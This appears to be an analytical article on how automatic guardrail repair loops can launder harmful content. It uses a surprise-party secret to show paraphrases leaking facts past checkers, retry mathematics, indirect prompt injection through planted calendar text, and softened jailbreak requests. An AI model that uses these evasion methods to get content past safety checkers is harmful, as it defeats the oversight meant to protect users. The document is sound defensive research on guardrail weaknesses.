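# Can attackers exploit an automatic repair loop to launder harmful content?

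## How an automatic repair loop works and what laundering means

AI chat systems often run behind a guardrail, a component outside the main model that inspects, changes or blocks its inputs or outputs. The simplest kind blocks the model's answer if it looks unsafe. A repair loop instead rewrites the flagged answer, checks the new version, and repeats until a version passes or the loop reaches a limit. The user sees the version that passed, or a refusal if none did. Developers have built such loops for general chatbots, medical advice and agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email or editing files.

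Attackers can exploit an automatic repair loop, at least in principle. A final safe verdict means only that the checker (the classifier or model that judges each draft) found nothing wrong with the last draft. If harmful information survives the rewriting in a form the checker misses, the loop delivers it with a safe verdict attached. Every extra attempt gives the checker another chance to make that mistake. Feedback can add to the problem, because the rewriter can use it to remove what the checker flagged and leave the harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this problem in loops that automatically improve prompts for contract review, where retries can end up satisfying the grader instead of doing the task.

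It is much less clear how often this would work against a determined attacker. Developers tested the loops described below mainly on fixed sets of prompts and answers. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, is a harder test.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a family shares a household assistant. The relatives are planning a surprise party for Nora, and the assistant knows six facts that it must keep from her:

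1. The party is on Saturday.
2. It starts at seven in the evening.
3. It is at the old boathouse.
4. Her brother Sam is the host.
5. The pretext is a quiet dinner with her friend Lena.
6. Ines, a friend from school, is flying in for it.

Nora asks what is happening at the weekend. The main model has read the relatives' messages, and its first draft tells her everything.

What happens next depends on the guardrail. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, describe a loop with clearly separated stages. PolicyMem has an assessor, which is the checker, and a separate rewriter. Both are small language models, and both work from a list of written policies. In outline the loop runs like this:

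```
assess the question and the draft -> verdict, evidence per policy
attempts = 0

while verdict is "unsafe" and attempts < B:
    named = text of the k policies with the most evidence
    draft = rewrite(question, draft, named)
    assess the question and the new draft -> verdict, evidence
    attempts = attempts + 1

if verdict is "safe":  deliver the draft
else:                  deliver the fallback refusal
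```

The assessor returns "unsafe" for Nora's question, along with a number for each policy. The loop picks the policies with the highest numbers, perhaps one about the time and place and another about the people involved. It passes their wording to the rewriter, along with the question and the flagged draft. The rewriter is supposed to fix the violations while keeping whatever was compliant and helpful. Where these aims conflict, it has to guess which details are harmless.

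The assessor then reads the new draft. If it passes, Nora gets it. If it fails, the policies that now have the most evidence go back to the rewriter for another attempt. The retry budget, B, is the maximum number of repairs per request. If the draft still fails after B repairs, Nora gets a fixed refusal. The assessor checks every rewrite before it leaves the loop, but another published design is ambiguous about whether this happens.

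The assessor's verdict rests on geometry. PolicyMem turns each written policy into a small subspace, by default eight directions in a space of 256 dimensions. It turns the question and the draft together into a single vector z, of length one, in the same space. The evidence for policy p is

e_p = ‖U_pᵀ z‖²

where the columns of the matrix U_p are the policy's eight directions, at right angles to each other and each of length one. The result always lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that z lies almost entirely within the policy's subspace, and a value near 0 means that it has almost nothing in common with it. The values need not add up to one, so a single draft can score high on several policies.

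PolicyMem then reduces all these numbers to seven summary statistics, including the highest value, the average and the gap between the top two. The final decision uses only those seven statistics, not the draft or the policies' names. This makes it easy to trace a verdict back to particular policies, but it also means that harmful content that doesn't change the policy scores cannot affect the verdict.

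Bei and colleagues trained the assessor first and froze it. They then trained the rewriter on its own candidate rewrites, using the assessor's scores to decide which ones counted as good. The same assessor later checks the rewriter's output, and it accepted 99.1% of initially flagged responses after a single rewrite. Bei and colleagues did not test the loop against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Blocking, retrying, repairing and editing words

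Plain blocking would have refused Nora's request at the first check. Block-and-retry discards the flagged draft and asks the model for a new one without saying what was wrong, so whether the second draft reveals the secret again is largely luck. PolicyMem uses feedback-guided repair, in which the rewriter is told which rule the draft broke and then revises it.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, compared these approaches on 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on their scale for responsible AI, which covers eight qualities from safety to transparency. Each method had up to three attempts. Block-and-retry brought 49.1% of the answers up to standard. A dedicated rewriting model with feedback brought 96.9% up to standard, but an AI judge rated its answers 22.3% less useful. Giving the feedback to the model that wrote the original answer brought 60.3% up to standard, with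 no significant loss of usefulness.

These figures need some care because the three researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, and success was measured by the product's own scores. Few of the failures involved dangerous content. Only 0.9% of all the answers in the study fell short on safety, compared with 93.0% on transparency. When Verma and colleagues left out the three qualities that nearly every answer failed, block-and-retry reached 79.8% and feedback to the original model 86.6%, a much smaller gap. The experiment is decent evidence that feedback moves an answer towards a passing score, but weak evidence that it removes harm.

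Word-level editing replaces only the risky words and keeps the rest of the text. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) does this with LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that can also fill gaps in a text. LLaDA-Guard edits the user's prompt, but the same method would suit the model's answer. It hides each word in turn and measures how far the unsafe score drops. It then masks the words with the largest drops and fills the gaps, conditioning on the text being safe. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, checks the result, and the process repeats until the text passes or the editing budget runs out.

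On average, 60.7% of the unsafe prompts ended up with a safe verdict, but the rate ranged from 99% on a test set called XSTest to 17% on OpenAI's moderation data. A conversion can also produce a safe prompt that no longer matches the user's request. In one example from Lek and colleagues, a prompt about the best ways to cause the end of the world became one about the best ways to understand the concept of the universe.

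A local edit can also remove an offensive word but preserve the harmful claim. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), a study of rewriting toxic text, found cases of this. In Nora's case, an editor that deletes "surprise" and "party" leaves the day, the hour and the boathouse in the text.

Builders use repair because a refusal, though simpler, discards the whole answer even when only one sentence is bad. Verma and colleagues say that throwing answers away causes delay, wastes computation and frustrates users. With agents, a refusal can stop the whole job. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested an existing guardrail that refused 88.8% of the time when the user's request carried malicious instructions, and the agent then completed 1.33% of its tasks.

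### How far the designs vary

Iterative rewriting is one way to make a model safer without retraining it. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 such methods and sorts them by whether they act on the model's input, internal workings or output. Only one of them, RAIN, rewrites its drafts iteratively. More recent designs use iterative rewriting in quite different ways.

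CareGuardAI (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) answers patients' medical questions and uses two checkers in parallel to review each draft. One scores the draft's clinical risk from 1 to 5, and the other scores the risk that it contains invented or illogical claims. The system releases an answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends both checkers' feedback to the model that wrote the draft, for up to three rounds. For example, a draft that tells a patient to take aspirin for a headache scores 4 for clinical risk, and the loop revises it into a more cautious answer that suggests seeing a clinician.

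With two checkers, a rewrite must get past both, which should help if they make different mistakes. In CareGuardAI, both run on the same model, Llama 3.1, so their mistakes may well overlap. The reported results also provide little evidence about the loop itself, because it rarely ran. On one benchmark of 450 prompts, only 1.1%, or about five, needed any refinement, so only those few cases support the finding that repair brought every risky answer on that benchmark down to a safe level.

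The description of CareGuardAI also contradicts itself about the last attempt. According to the text, the system blocks an answer that is still unsafe after three rounds and sends a refusal. In the printed algorithm, however, each round checks a draft and then rewrites it, so the third rewrite is never checked. The algorithm then returns that rewrite and routes it to a "fallback or escalation protocol". A developer who copied the algorithm literally could pass an unchecked draft to the next step. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but the same mistake in a real system would be useful to an attacker.

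Carolina Guide answers students' questions about academic rules at the University of South Carolina. Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, write that its guardrail corrects minor violations automatically and rejects major ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the guardrail replaces the draft with a refusal template after any violation. If the first account is right, an attacker could try to make a serious violation pass for a minor one, so that the guardrail corrects the answer instead of rejecting it. The corrected answer then goes straight to the component that formats it for the student.

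The system can also repair a student's question. When it rejects a question as out of scope, it looks for related material it is allowed to discuss and offers the student reworded questions to click on. Torkian and Zhou added this to avoid refusals that give the student no next step.

Repair loops for agents check proposed actions instead of text. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer returns its reason for blocking an action, and the agent may retry twice. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass an action, block it, or send back corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the action and sends a human an alert with the full history. The human can then see a persistent attacker's repeated attempts, whereas a plain fallback refusal alerts no one.

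### Residual payload and laundering

Whether a repair worked depends on the residual payload, the share of the forbidden information that a reader can still recover from the delivered text. In the party example, this is the number of facts that Nora could now state correctly, divided by six.

Suppose the loop delivers this: "Keep Saturday evening free. Sam has something in mind, down where you learned to row." The text no longer contains the words "party", "surprise" and "boathouse". Nora learned to row at the boathouse, so she can recover the day, the host and the place, and the residual payload is 3/6. A stranger could recover only the day and the host, for a payload of 2/6. The checker often reads the text as a stranger would, without the background that makes a hint obvious to the recipient.

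The measure is rough because it gives every fact equal weight, even though the pretext alone might ruin the evening and the host's name might not. Pieces of dangerous information can differ much more in importance, because one step may be hard to work out while the rest are common knowledge.

Laundering happens when harmful content passes through repair and is delivered as safe while still useful for the harm. The checker must have flagged an earlier draft and then passed a rewritten draft that the loop delivered, and the residual payload of the delivered text must be high enough to serve the harm. How high depends on the case. One fact in six could spoil a surprise, whereas half of a procedure that needs every step may be useless. Laundering can happen by accident or because an attacker tries to cause it.

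| Outcome | First draft flagged? | Final verdict | What Nora can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jailbreak | No | Safe, or no check | Most or all of the facts |
| Successful repair | Yes | Safe | Nothing useful |
| Laundering | Yes | Safe | Enough to spoil the surprise |
| Fallback refusal | Yes | Unsafe on every attempt | None of the facts |

*PatchBench* (2026) defines a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt that elicits a response the model should refuse. A jailbreak succeeds as soon as the model complies, without any repair. It can still lead to laundering if the checker catches the harmful draft and the rewriter cleans it up just enough to pass.

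Bei and colleagues asked a general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, to repair an answer that contained instructions for hurting someone. The model's rewrite mentioned the possible consequences but kept the harmful instructions. This would have been laundering if a checker had given the rewrite credit for the warning.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) uses "laundering" in a related sense, to mean rewording a harmful request so that the bad intent no longer shows. This does not involve a repair loop. The study scores each response separately for how unsafe it is and for how practical it would be for the original purpose. A test of a repair loop needs both scores, because a safe verdict alone doesn't show whether the loop repaired the content or laundered it.

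### Three attackers

The most obvious attacker is a user who wants forbidden content. If Nora suspects something, she can ask about her weekend in ten different ways. She sees every answer the loop delivers and can use each one to choose her next question.

A third party can attack without talking to the assistant, by planting text that the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* tests guardrails against both it and malicious requests from users. A prankster cousin might leave text in the family calendar that steers the assistant towards mentioning the boathouse whenever Nora asks about her week. Nora's question is harmless, so a check on it finds nothing. The cousin usually cannot see the answers, which makes it harder to learn from failed attempts.

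Another attacker may want the service to fail, which doesn't require any harmful content to get out. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies such denial-of-service attacks on the guardrails of agents. A repair loop lets an attacker trigger more work per request than a plain block does. In PolicyMem's loop with a budget of three, a draft that never passes takes four checks and three rewrites, while plain blocking would take one check. If enough of those requests arrive at once, Sam cannot get the assistant to confirm the catering.

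## How harmful information can survive a rewrite

A rewriter has to remove whatever broke the rule and keep the rest of the answer, since an empty answer would be no better than a refusal. When the problem is only the wording, as in a draft that gives good tax advice but insults the user, the rewriter can do both by cutting the insult. But the two goals conflict when the information itself breaks the rule. In the assistant's answer to Nora, the facts that break the rule are also the facts that answer her question, so the more of the answer the rewriter keeps, the more of the secret it reveals.

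A good paraphrase preserves meaning, so a rewriter that only changes the wording of a harmful answer can alter every sentence and still reveal all the harmful information. Developers encourage this when they score a rewriter on how useful its answers remain, because an answer's usefulness often depends on its details.

### Four rewrites of the party secret

Suppose the first draft for Nora reads, "Sam is hosting your surprise party on Saturday at seven, at the old boathouse. The quiet dinner with Lena is a pretext, and Ines is flying in." This draft contains all six facts. Here are four ways a rewriter might respond when the checker flags it.

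| Rewrite | Delivered text | Residual payload |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted keyword | "Sam is hosting on Saturday at seven, at the old boathouse. The quiet dinner with Lena is a pretext, and Ines is flying in." | 6/6 |
| Softened tone | "You might like to keep Saturday free from about seven. Sam is hosting a little something at the old boathouse, so that quiet dinner with Lena may just be a cover story. A friend from school may be flying in too." | 5/6 |
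| Added warning | "Some people would rather not know what others have planned for them, so think before you read on." The original draft follows, unchanged. | 6/6 |
| Full removal | "Your calendar has dinner with Lena on Saturday, and the market is open on Sunday morning." | 0/6 |

Deleting "your surprise party" removes only the name of the event, which Nora can guess, and none of the six facts.

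The softened version sounds vague but omits only one fact, Ines's name. If Nora has just one school friend who lives abroad, she can still work out who is coming, and the score goes back up to 6/6. A reader who collects several rewrites can also recover more than any one of them reveals.

The warning adds a sentence and removes nothing, much like the repair of violent instructions that Bei and colleagues got from a general-purpose model.

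Only the last rewrite keeps the secret, even though it shares the words "dinner", "Lena" and "Saturday" with the leaking draft. Those words are harmless here because Nora already knows about the dinner and nothing tells her that it is a pretext. A filter that blocked them would block the only good repair. Removing details can still hint at the secret if the omission is noticeable. If an assistant lists Nora's plans for Friday and Sunday but skips Saturday, the gap draws her attention to Saturday.

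### The same meaning can get a different score

Laundering works only if the checker also passes the rewritten draft. Some of the best evidence that wording alone can change a checker's score comes from a defence. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) targets attackers who use an automated judge to score each answer for harm and then use the score to choose their next question. It rewrites each answer before the attacker receives it, keeping the meaning but changing the judge's score, so that the score misleads the attacker. In tests with five attacks that ran over several turns of conversation, this lowered the attackers' success rate.

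To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues took moderately harmful answers from a public dataset and had a language model reword them, making some versions sound more harmful and others less. They scored the versions with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that developers also use as a checker, and paired versions that had the same meaning but different scores. At run time, a component called the Semantic Gate rejects a rewrite unless it and the original imply each other.

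D-Judge favours rewrites that look more harmful than they are. An attacker exploiting a repair loop would want rewrites that look less harmful than they are, and the rewording towards "less harmful" suggests that this is possible too. Gong and colleagues chose moderately harmful answers because small changes of wording can shift such answers' scores, so the evidence is weaker for flagrantly harmful content.

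The question that comes with an answer can also sway a checker. Lek and colleagues showed 250 safe answers to several guard models twice, once after a safe question and once after an unsafe one. With the unsafe question, the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 31 for WildGuard. Verdicts hardly changed for two guards that use a separate template for judging answers. Nora's question about her weekend is innocent, which could help a leaking answer pass a checker like Qwen3Guard, but this is an inference because the test covered only safe answers.

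Qwen3Guard also approved Lek and colleagues' word-level edits, so their conversion rate doesn't show whether the edits removed the harmful request or only the words that trigger Qwen3Guard.

### Two precedents from computer security

Programmers ran into related problems long before language models existed. MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers filters that reduce their input to something unsafe. Suppose a filter deletes the word "party" once from its input. If the input is "parpartyty", the filter deletes the five letters in the middle, and the remaining letters form "party". MITRE lists real cases in which filters for file paths and for scripts on web pages failed this way.

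A repair loop that checks the text again after the deletion would catch the reassembled word. CareGuardAI's algorithm, as printed, delivers its last rewrite unchecked, so it would miss a word reassembled in that rewrite, which is another reason to worry about it.

Checking again does not always help, because text can become harmful after the last check. Cross-site scripting, or XSS, plants code in a web page so that it runs in another visitor's browser. Websites use sanitizers to strip the active parts out of HTML, the language of web pages. *mXSS Attacks* (Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, 2013) described mutation XSS, in which text is harmless when each filter inspects it but becomes active when the browser alters it while inserting it into the page. Nearly all webmail services were vulnerable. In many of them, clicking "Reply" could be enough to set off the attack, since this made the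 browser process the message a second time.

Harmful HTML can survive cleaning because two programs parse the same text, as the browser engineer Braun explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (2025). A typical sanitizer parses the text into a tree of page elements, removes the dangerous ones and turns the tree back into text. The browser then parses that text again, in a particular place on the page, where the same characters can mean something different. Under WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, part of the HTML standard, cleaned HTML no longer counts as cleaned once a developer has turned it back into text.

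The problem persisted in 2024, when *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* tested 11 sanitizers with HTML that is hard to parse, and an automated tool got past nine of them. In one form of the attack, the sanitizer's cleaning turns harmless markup into a working exploit. All 11 also removed harmless content.

Browser makers have responded with a command called setHTML(). It parses the text once, in the place where the content will appear, removes the dangerous parts and inserts the result directly, so the developer never gets cleaned text to parse again. Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standard version, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026).

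The comparison with language holds in that a safe verdict applies to the text as the checker interpreted it, and the reader may interpret it differently. The verdict also applies only to the text the checker saw. If another component translates, shortens or reformats the answer after the last check, the user receives text that the loop never approved. Carolina Guide has such a formatting step. The remedy in WHATWG's standard is to treat the text as untrusted and clean it again at its destination. The same remedy applies here, so the final check should run after all other components have finished changing the answer.

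An attack that the HTML standard calls a script gadget is even closer to Nora's case. The attacker inserts markup that looks inert, but code already on the page interprets it and makes it run. Similarly, Nora uses her memory to interpret the hint about the place where she learned to row. The standard lists script gadgets among the attacks that the new sanitizer cannot prevent.

The comparison fails in other respects. The text in a mutation attack contains no working script when the filter inspects it, whereas a leaking paraphrase already contains the information and the checker misses it. Browsers also follow a published standard, so engineers can have the sanitizer and the browser use the same parser, but they can't give the checker Nora's memory. And a script either runs or doesn't, while a leak can range from one fact to all six, so a single yes-or-no verdict on a draft doesn't show how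 much leaked.

### When a model accepts its own toned-down request

Softening can get harmful requests accepted, not just harmful answers. *Self-HarmLLM* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model would answer a harmful request that it had toned down itself. The toned-down version kept the original intent but made the harm less obvious, and the model received it in a new session with no memory of the first. The study used 110 harmful requests, ten from each of 11 categories, and three models: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

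Kim and colleagues counted successes in two ways. Human raters judged whether the new version had kept the intent and whether the answer was harmful. An automated test checked only for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Each cell in the table gives the human figure, then the automated figure, as a share of all 110 requests.

| Model | Original request | Toned down | Toned down, with examples to follow |
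|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.5% / 10.9% | 20.9% / 91.8% | 32.7% / 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.8% / 5.5% | 5.5% / 51.8% | 15.5% / 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.6% / 98.2% | 33.6% / 95.5% | 40.9% / 98.2% |

By the human count, toning down the requests made GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 several times more likely to answer harmfully. The measured rate fell for the DeepSeek model, which had already answered 44% of the original requests harmfully. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted a request as a failure if it lost its intent in the rewording.

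Rewrites often lost the intent. GPT-3.5-turbo produced a version that kept the intent and hid the harm for only 32 of the 110 requests, or 51 when it had examples to follow. Once it had such a version, it gave a harmful answer about 70% of the time. These models mainly struggled to reword a request while keeping its meaning. Newer models are much better at rewording text, but they may also be better at recognizing a harmful request that has been reworded. The experiment can't show which improvement matters more, because Kim and colleagues tried each request once on three weak models, with few raters, and themselves call the study "toy-level".

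The automated figures were on average 52 percentage points higher than the human ones across the six toned-down conditions. The models often refused in their own words or gave a harmless reply, and the automated test counted both as successful attacks. The test exaggerated the danger because it relied on surface features. A checker in a repair loop could miss harmful content for the same reason, for example if it took an apologetic opening as a sign that the rest of the answer was harmless.

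The result applies most directly to guardrails that repair the user's request, as LLaDA-Guard does. If a guardrail softens a harmful request but keeps its intent, it does the rewording that the attacker would otherwise have to do.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

Paraphrasing has also worked well as a defence against one kind of attack. In 2023, attackers could use an optimisation program to find a string of odd-looking characters that made a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. These strings depend on their exact wording. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it, which usually removed the string.

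| Model | Attack success without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing | Harmful request alone, no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The last column explains the other two because paraphrasing removed the attack string and brought each model back roughly to how it treats a plain harmful request. The defence therefore looks excellent on Vicuna, which refuses nearly all such requests, but did very little for Alpaca, which answers nearly all of them.

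In one example from Jain and colleagues, a paraphraser reworded a request for a plan to break into a network as a more formal request for a strategy to do the same thing. Vicuna then refused it. The paraphrase helped because the request was still clearly harmful and Vicuna was trained to refuse such requests. In a repair loop, by contrast, the harmful content is already in the draft, so no later model has to comply with a request to produce it, and the paraphrase can make it harder for the checker to detect.

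ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, which accounts for Alpaca's small improvement. A repair loop gets some of the same protection if its rewriter can refuse.

The defence also made answers to harmless prompts about 10% worse for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% worse for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could make it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly (tokens are the word fragments that models process). They expected this to be much harder without such access. A rewriter in a repair loop is in a similar position, because it works on text that an attacker may have influenced.

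Later tests confirm that the defence doesn't work against attacks that rely on meaning. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts that use fluent, ordinary language, such as role play and hypothetical scenarios, and contain no odd string to disrupt. They tested six defences against these prompts on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. One defence, Semantic Smoothing, rewrites the prompt in seven ways that preserve its meaning and takes a majority vote over the results. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence and 16.0% with Semantic Smoothing.

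The increase is small enough to be due to chance. A standard test comparing 80 successes in 600 conversations with 192 in 1,200 gives a p-value of about 0.14. But there is no sign that the defence helps. The attack lies in the meaning of the request, which all seven versions preserve, so voting among them can't stop it. A rewrite that changed the meaning enough to break the attack would also spoil harmless requests.

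Another of the six defences, Self-Denoised Smoothing, had mixed results. It hides 30% of the prompt at random and has the model fill the gaps, then repeats this and takes a vote. Attack success fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt nearly determines the rest, so the model rebuilds the attack. That explanation fits Phi-4 better than Granite, where something about the gap-filling clearly helped. The same thing can happen when a repair loop masks a few words of a draft. If "boathouse" is removed from a sentence about oars, a jetty and the river, the rewriter may put it back, and Nora can certainly infer it even if the rewriter doesn't.

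Both averages depend heavily on those two models, because the other four refused all 100 prompts even without a defence. The prompts were also public, and nobody had tuned them against the defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

### Answering afresh instead of editing

If a faithful rewrite preserves the harm, one remedy is to not show the rewriter the harmful draft. The system works out which part of the request it may answer, and a model answers that part from scratch. For Nora, the permitted part might be what is on her own calendar and what is open in town. The model receives only that narrower question, her calendar and the public listings. None of these mention the party, so the model can't paraphrase what the draft said about the boathouse. The checker then inspects the new answer as usual.

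Fresh generation has to withhold the source of the secret as well as the draft. Block-and-retry also starts again, but it gives the model the same question and the same relatives' messages, so the model can still reveal the secret. Withholding the source is easy when the secret is in a known set of messages, but harder when the model learned dangerous knowledge in training, because there is no file to withhold. Protection then depends entirely on the narrower question, and the model's answer may still include more than it should.

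For CWE-182, MITRE similarly advises programmers to list the inputs they accept and either reject everything else or convert it into something on the list, rather than rely only on searching for bad input. A colour field, for example, can accept only "red" and "blue". Nobody can list every acceptable input to a conversation, but a developer can list the sources that an answer to Nora may use.

The Semantic Gate in D-Judge (Gong et al.) rejects a rewrite that no longer implies what the original said. A repair loop could also use the reverse of this test, rejecting any answer that still implies one of the six facts, whatever words it uses. The test would need a list of the secrets and would miss hints that only Nora understands.

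Generating a fresh answer moves some of the risk from the answer to the request, because a component has to decide which part of the request is permitted. The Self-HarmLLM results show how a softened request can look acceptable. If the component accepts a politely worded harmful request, the model will write a harmful answer from scratch, and only the checker is left to stop it.

Even when the remedy works, it throws away the good parts of the draft along with the bad and generates another complete answer where an edit might have changed a few words. The new answer may also be too narrow to help. Verma and colleagues found only a small gap between block-and-retry and feedback to the original model once they left out the qualities that nearly every answer failed. This suggests that starting again loses little, but their retries did not restrict what the model could draw on, and a restricted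 model would probably lose more. If a page of good tax advice contains one insult, deleting the insult takes less work and keeps all of the advice.

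## Why retrying until the checker accepts lets more harm through

Block-and-retry stops at the first draft the checker accepts, so the risk depends on how often the model writes harmful drafts as well as how often the checker misses them. It can still look safer than editing, because a fresh draft carries nothing over from the flagged one.

### The chance of delivering harm

Suppose Nora asks a question that makes the assistant reveal the party in most of its drafts. Let h be the chance that a draft is harmful, m the checker's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. From here on, B counts every draft, including the first, so a budget of three retries gives B = 4. Assume for now that the drafts are independent and that these chances stay the same from draft to draft. These assumptions suit block-and-retry better than the informed rewriting that Verma and colleagues tested, where feedback changes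 the next draft.

The checker accepts a draft either because the draft is harmful and the checker misses it, or because it is harmless and there is no false alarm. The chance of acceptance per draft is therefore

a = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)

The loop reaches draft number k only if the checker rejected all the drafts before it, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1). So the chance of delivering harm at draft k is hm(1 − a)^(k−1). Adding this up from the first draft to the last gives

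P(harm delivered) = (hm / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^B)

The fraction hm/a is the share of accepted drafts that are harmful. The other factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one draft, and only this factor grows with B. Retrying therefore turns refusals into answers without changing the share of answers that are harmful.

Suppose 90% of drafts are harmful (h = 0.9), and the checker misses 2% of harmful drafts (m = 0.02) and rejects 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05). It then accepts 11.3% of all drafts (a = 0.113), and 15.9% of those it accepts are harmful. That share is much higher than the 2% miss rate because harmful drafts outnumber harmless ones nine to one.

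| Drafts allowed | Harm delivered | Harmless answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.5% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 17.9% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 32.0% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 58.7% | 30.1% |
| No limit | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0% |

### Why the attacker tries to raise h

Most users ask questions that rarely produce a harmful draft. With the same checker, the risk for different values of h looks like this:

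| h | One draft | Four drafts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 0.021% | 0.021% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 6.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 7.6% | 67.6% |

At h = 0.01, allowing four drafts instead of one reduces refusals from 5.9% of requests to about one in 80,000, and the risk of harm hardly changes. A developer who tests only on ordinary traffic will conclude that retrying has almost no downside.

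An attacker can largely determine h by choosing the question. If Nora asks what is on at the weekend, the assistant can mention the market. If she asks why Sam needs the boathouse, nearly every informative answer reveals something secret. When h = 1, the checker can accept a draft only by mistake, and a loop with no retry limit runs until that happens.

The same limit appears when language models write computer programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then tested that program more thoroughly. Resampling cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so that chance limits a model's accuracy however many attempts it gets. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong.

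Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs accepted on later attempts were more likely to be wrong. Easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to pass the checker. Their model divides tasks into easy and hard. With the values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, it implies that 16% of programs accepted at the first attempt are wrong, 42% at the second and 58% at the third.

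A repair loop with mixed traffic should behave similarly. Suppose one request in 100 comes from an attacker with h = 0.9 and the rest have h = 0.01. Then 0.04% of accepted first drafts are harmful, compared with 12.8% of accepted fourth drafts, because most ordinary requests have left the loop by then.

Measurements with a single retry are less clear. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 coding tasks and allowed one new attempt when a basic check failed. A fresh attempt raised the success rate from 51.4% to 59.7% for one model and from 55.6% to 62.5% for the other, although neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The check accepted many wrong programs, including 25 of the 69 it accepted from Ornith and 11 of the 62 from Gemma. The published totals imply that the share of accepted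 programs that were wrong rose for Ornith, from 17 of 54 on first attempts to 8 of 15 on second attempts, but not for Gemma, where it was 9 of 49 and then 2 of 13.

### When the checker repeats its mistakes

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but a checker that misses a hint about the boathouse once will probably miss similar hints again. In the extreme case, it misses every harmful draft for 2% of requests and none for the other 98%. Retrying then lets almost no additional harm through, because for any given request, either the first harmful draft gets through or none does.

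A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the checker misses only 0.2% of harmful drafts on familiar subjects, which account for 95% of requests, but 36.2% on the remaining subjects, its blind spots. The average miss rate is still 2%. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.05 as before:

| Requests | Miss rate | Harm with one draft | Harm with four drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects (95%) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
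| Blind spots (5%) | 36.2% | 32.6% | 68.7% |
| All requests | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% |

An attacker who finds a blind spot succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A developer who looks only at the average might miss this, because the overall risk with four drafts is lower than the 6.1% that independence would give.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares picking outputs by score with training a model on that score. Both can favour outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly, and a larger pool of samples can include outputs that trigger rarer scoring errors. A scoring error does no damage if it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. In a repair loop, the kinds of draft a checker misses therefore matter as much as how many it misses.

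### An attacker who asks again

A harmless answer ends the loop, so the risk from a single request levels off at 15.9% in the first example. An attacker who gets a harmless answer can exceed this limit by submitting the request again. With independent errors and four drafts per request, ten submissions raise the chance of at least one harmful answer from 6.1% to about 47%.

Because the checker tends to repeat its mistakes, an attacker gains more from rewording a request than from resending it. In the blind-spot example, sending the same request ten times succeeds about 11% of the time on average, since most requests concern subjects that the checker handles well. If the attacker rewords the request so that each version has a new 5% chance of hitting a blind spot, ten attempts succeed about 34% of the time.

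Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied repeated attacks on models without a repair loop. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. After many attempts, N, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is roughly

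1 − C × N^(−α)

where α and C depend on the shape of the curve. If α is 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the share of requests that still resist. If every request had the same chance of success, that share would shrink much faster.

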